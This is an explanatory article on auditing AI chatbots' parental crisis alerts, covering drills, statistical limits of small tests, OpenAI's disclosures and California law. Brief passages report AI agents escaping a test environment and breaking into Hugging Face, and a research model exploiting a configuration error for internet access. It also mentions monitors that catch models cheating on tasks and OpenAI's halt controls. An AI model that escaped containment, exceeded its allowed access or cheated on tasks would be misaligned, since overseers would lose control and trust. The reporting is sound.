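Timed drills test the people as well as the software behind a safeguard such as a parental alert. Staff send a made-up emergency through the whole procedure without warning whoever is on duty, and record when each step finishes.

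| Step | Tuesday, 3 p.m. | Sunday, 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the message | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Chat waits for a reviewer | 12 minutes | 170 minutes |
| Reviewer decides | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Alert reaches the parent | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 22 minutes | 181 minutes |

Both drills produced an alert, so both would have passed a check on whether alerts arrive. Sunday's alert missed OpenAI's one-hour target by two hours, and almost all of the delay was in the queue. A company could drill a police referral in the same way, stopping just before the call. It might learn that its contact details for a foreign police force are out of date.

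OpenAI has run something like a drill for a different danger. In July 2026, some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with new monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, over 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a good result, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done. A harder drill would use an emergency the system's designers had never seen.

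### What twelve silent accounts can prove

Outside testers usually have only a few accounts, which limits what they can conclude. Suppose they send explicit messages about suicide from 12 linked accounts and no parent receives an alert. Let p be the true alert rate, the chance that such a conversation on an active account produces an alert. The chance of 12 misses in a row is (1 − p)¹². With 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out any rate that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution to

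(1 − p)¹² = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22 per cent. The alert could therefore work about one time in five, and the testers could still see nothing.

The 12 in this formula is the number of accounts on which alerts were active. The calculation has to exclude accounts still waiting for activation because they couldn't have produced a prompt alert, however good the system was.

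| Active accounts | Highest alert rate the testers can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0 | 100% |

When a company objects that some test accounts were inactive, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media's, the number of inactive accounts matters a great deal. Six active accounts would still be enough for a serious criticism, because a system that catches 90 per cent of the conversations it should would miss six in a row about once in a million tries. Testers would learn very little from one active account, and nothing if all were inactive.

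The formula also assumes that each account is an independent trial. If the 12 accounts share four scripts and the classifier always misses one of them, the three accounts using that script will fail together. In the worst case, the testers have only four independent results, and the highest rate they can't rule out rises from 22 to 53 per cent. Adding new scripts would therefore be more useful than adding accounts that reuse the same ones.

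Testers need far more accounts to show that a safeguard works well. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that a system detects more than 95 per cent of clear crisis messages, they would need 59 successes in a row, or 93 trials in total if the system missed one. A few prompt alerts are encouraging but can't show that a product meets Common Sense Media's threshold.

Outside testers know when they linked an account and when they sent a message, but not when the company's identity checks finished or whether the necessary feature flag was on. They need to know when alerts became active for each account and, for each message, when software flagged it, a reviewer made a decision and an alert went out.

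Suppose a tester sends a test message at 14:00 and has received no alert by 18:00. If alerts on that account became active at 16:30, she should leave the trial out of the alert rate and count it as evidence about activation. If alerts were already active that morning, she could use the other recorded times to find which step failed.

Companies often have a good reason to withhold such records, since they reveal what real users wrote, but that reason doesn't apply when the teenagers are fictional. If a company worried that the records would teach people how to avoid detection, it could share them in confidence after the test. Tom Siegel, head of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that he hoped OpenAI would share data with outside researchers.

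### What OpenAI discloses about live products

A model's test score doesn't measure how many users have the safeguard. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of crises but, as in an earlier example, alerts are in force for only 6 per cent of the teenagers on a service. If crises are equally common among teenagers with and without alerts, parents would be alerted to 5.4 per cent of all crises. Improving the detector to 99 per cent would raise this to 5.9 per cent, while doubling coverage would raise it to 10.8 per cent.

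Most of the published evidence is about how models respond. GPT-4o's score of 73.5 per cent in longer self-harm conversations, which the Raine complaint takes from a system card, describes how the model answered test prompts. Common Sense Media's hotline figures also describe chatbot answers. Neither measures how many teenagers had alerts turned on.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, states that the company monitors its most capable models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal uses that involve tools. "Most" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent. The statement also doesn't show what share of users is covered, since one setting might have hundreds of millions of users and another a few hundred. These monitors look for unsafe behaviour by the model, such as cheating on a task, so parents can't conclude from the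 statement that OpenAI is checking their children's chats for signs of a crisis.

The measures are much more specific for models still in research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops too.

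Engineers call this failing closed, and it makes a silent failure unlikely because people notice when their work stops. Parental alerts shouldn't fail closed in quite the same way, because shutting teenagers out of ChatGPT whenever the alert system broke down could cut one off in the middle of a crisis. The company could instead tell linked parents that alerts were temporarily off, so they wouldn't rely on them.

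OpenAI has also been more precise about lapses in research than in its consumer product. According to EconoTimes, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The news report of the technical issue that may have delayed parental alerts gave no such dates. Employees can propose disclosing a safety incident publicly, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group handles disagreements. So the company decides which lapses the public hears about, unless a law requires disclosure or somebody leaks them.

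Outside evaluators are getting deeper access, though mostly to study the models. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, the organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training.

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
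|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training |

None of these assignments includes parental alerts, age prediction or the time a new link takes to become active. With the same kind of access, an evaluator could look up each test account in the monitoring records, which would settle most of the argument over the missing alerts in an afternoon.

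Companies' obligations on catastrophic risk may partly explain the difference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's and the EU's rules for the most advanced models, covers dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A missed parental alert is hard to class as one of these dangers.

The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans for early 2027 is more likely to include figures about consumer safeguards. But Constantin describes it as a report on violence prevention, so it may not cover suicide alerts. Totals for bans and police referrals would show that OpenAI used the procedure, but not how often it failed to use it when it should have. As evidence of operating effectiveness, OpenAI could add how long flagged chats waited for a reviewer, how many were still waiting at the end of the period, and on which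 days detection was down.

### What the law requires, and from when

California has gone furthest in regulating the safeguards that families use. Its laws differ in whether they require a company to have a written procedure, to have one that works, or to prove that it works.

| Law | Main dates | What it demands | Consumer harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | In effect since 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | A written and published procedure, plus a yearly count of crisis referrals | Suicide and self-harm, for users of any age |
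| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Most duties from 1 July 2027; first audit by 1 January 2029 | Working settings and a crisis procedure, with proof from an independent auditor | A wide range of harms to children |
| AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Registration and independence of auditors | Only through the audits it governs |

California's SB 243 requires a company to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before it lets a companion chatbot talk to users. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. A company could do both and still have a detector that no longer works. Earlier drafts of the bill also required outside audits, according to Built In, a technology news site.

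The annual reports will provide some evidence that safeguards are operating. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. But if referrals fell from 50,000 one year to 30,000 the next, users may have had fewer crises, the detector may have got worse, or a new model may have stopped giving the crisis line's number. To distinguish between these explanations, the state would need to know how many conversations called for a referral, which is harder to count.

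Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, replaces SB 243's special rules for minors with a longer list of duties. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker advertises it.

Some duties in California's companion chatbot law are easy for an outsider to check. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, a child's account must by default limit continuous use to one hour and total use to two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account may change these limits. A tester can check whether the limits work by timing use of a child's account.

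The crisis duty is harder to check and also weaker than many parents may expect. Eichen and Leong explain that when a company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line. A company could therefore meet this duty without alerting any parent, although *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, lists notice to parents among the bill's protections.

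The duty also begins only once the company has determined that there is a threat. If its detector is broken, the company could miss a threat to a child and never be required to act. An auditor would need test accounts to discover this failure, because checking only the cases in which staff had found a threat would not reveal it.

If a company notifies a parent, or learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant conversation records for at least three years. This could be one of the law's most useful provisions for a family trying to work out why no alert came, but the conversation alone wouldn't show whether alerts were active. If nobody tells the company about a case it missed, it also has no reason to keep the records.

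By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must also test with children and parents whether safety features are easy to find, clear and usable. These tests could catch a settings page that shows alerts as on before they are active, but only if researchers ask parents what they think "on" means, as well as whether they can find the switch.

The audit comes closest to a test of operating effectiveness because it covers whether the company follows its policies as well as whether it has them. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the auditor must report whether the company has "established and adhered to" policies and practices that comply with the law, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The audits will be more thorough if auditors test live accounts and reconcile alerts than if they mostly read documents and interview staff.

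A company already offering a chatbot in July 2027 has until 1 January 2029 for its first audit, 18 months after most of the duties begin. Later audits follow every two years, and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children. A fault that began just after one audit could last almost until the next unless the company found it first. The public will see only a high-level summary, although the attorney general can demand the full report for cause. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual gross revenue don't have to submit or publish a summary.

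Penalties give companies a reason to look for faults sooner. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If an unlawful fault affected 2,000 children, the maximum would be $10 million for negligence or $30 million for an intentional violation. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations, including failures in the crisis procedure and parental controls, can also sue. Prosecutors need to know how many children had a broken safeguard to calculate the penalty, so they will want the same coverage records that outside testers have been asking for.

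AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits. Auditors can't take on a company if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. The law doesn't itself require any chatbot to be audited. The journalist Richard Ramos reported that a companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

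The first audits under Adam's Law are due by the day auditor registration becomes compulsory, so companies will probably commission many of them in 2028, before then. A company could reduce doubts about its first audit by choosing an auditor who already meets the independence rules.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028. Annual audits could catch a fault sooner than audits every two years, but they would help a family waiting for a parental alert only if auditors had to examine consumer safeguards as well as catastrophic risks.
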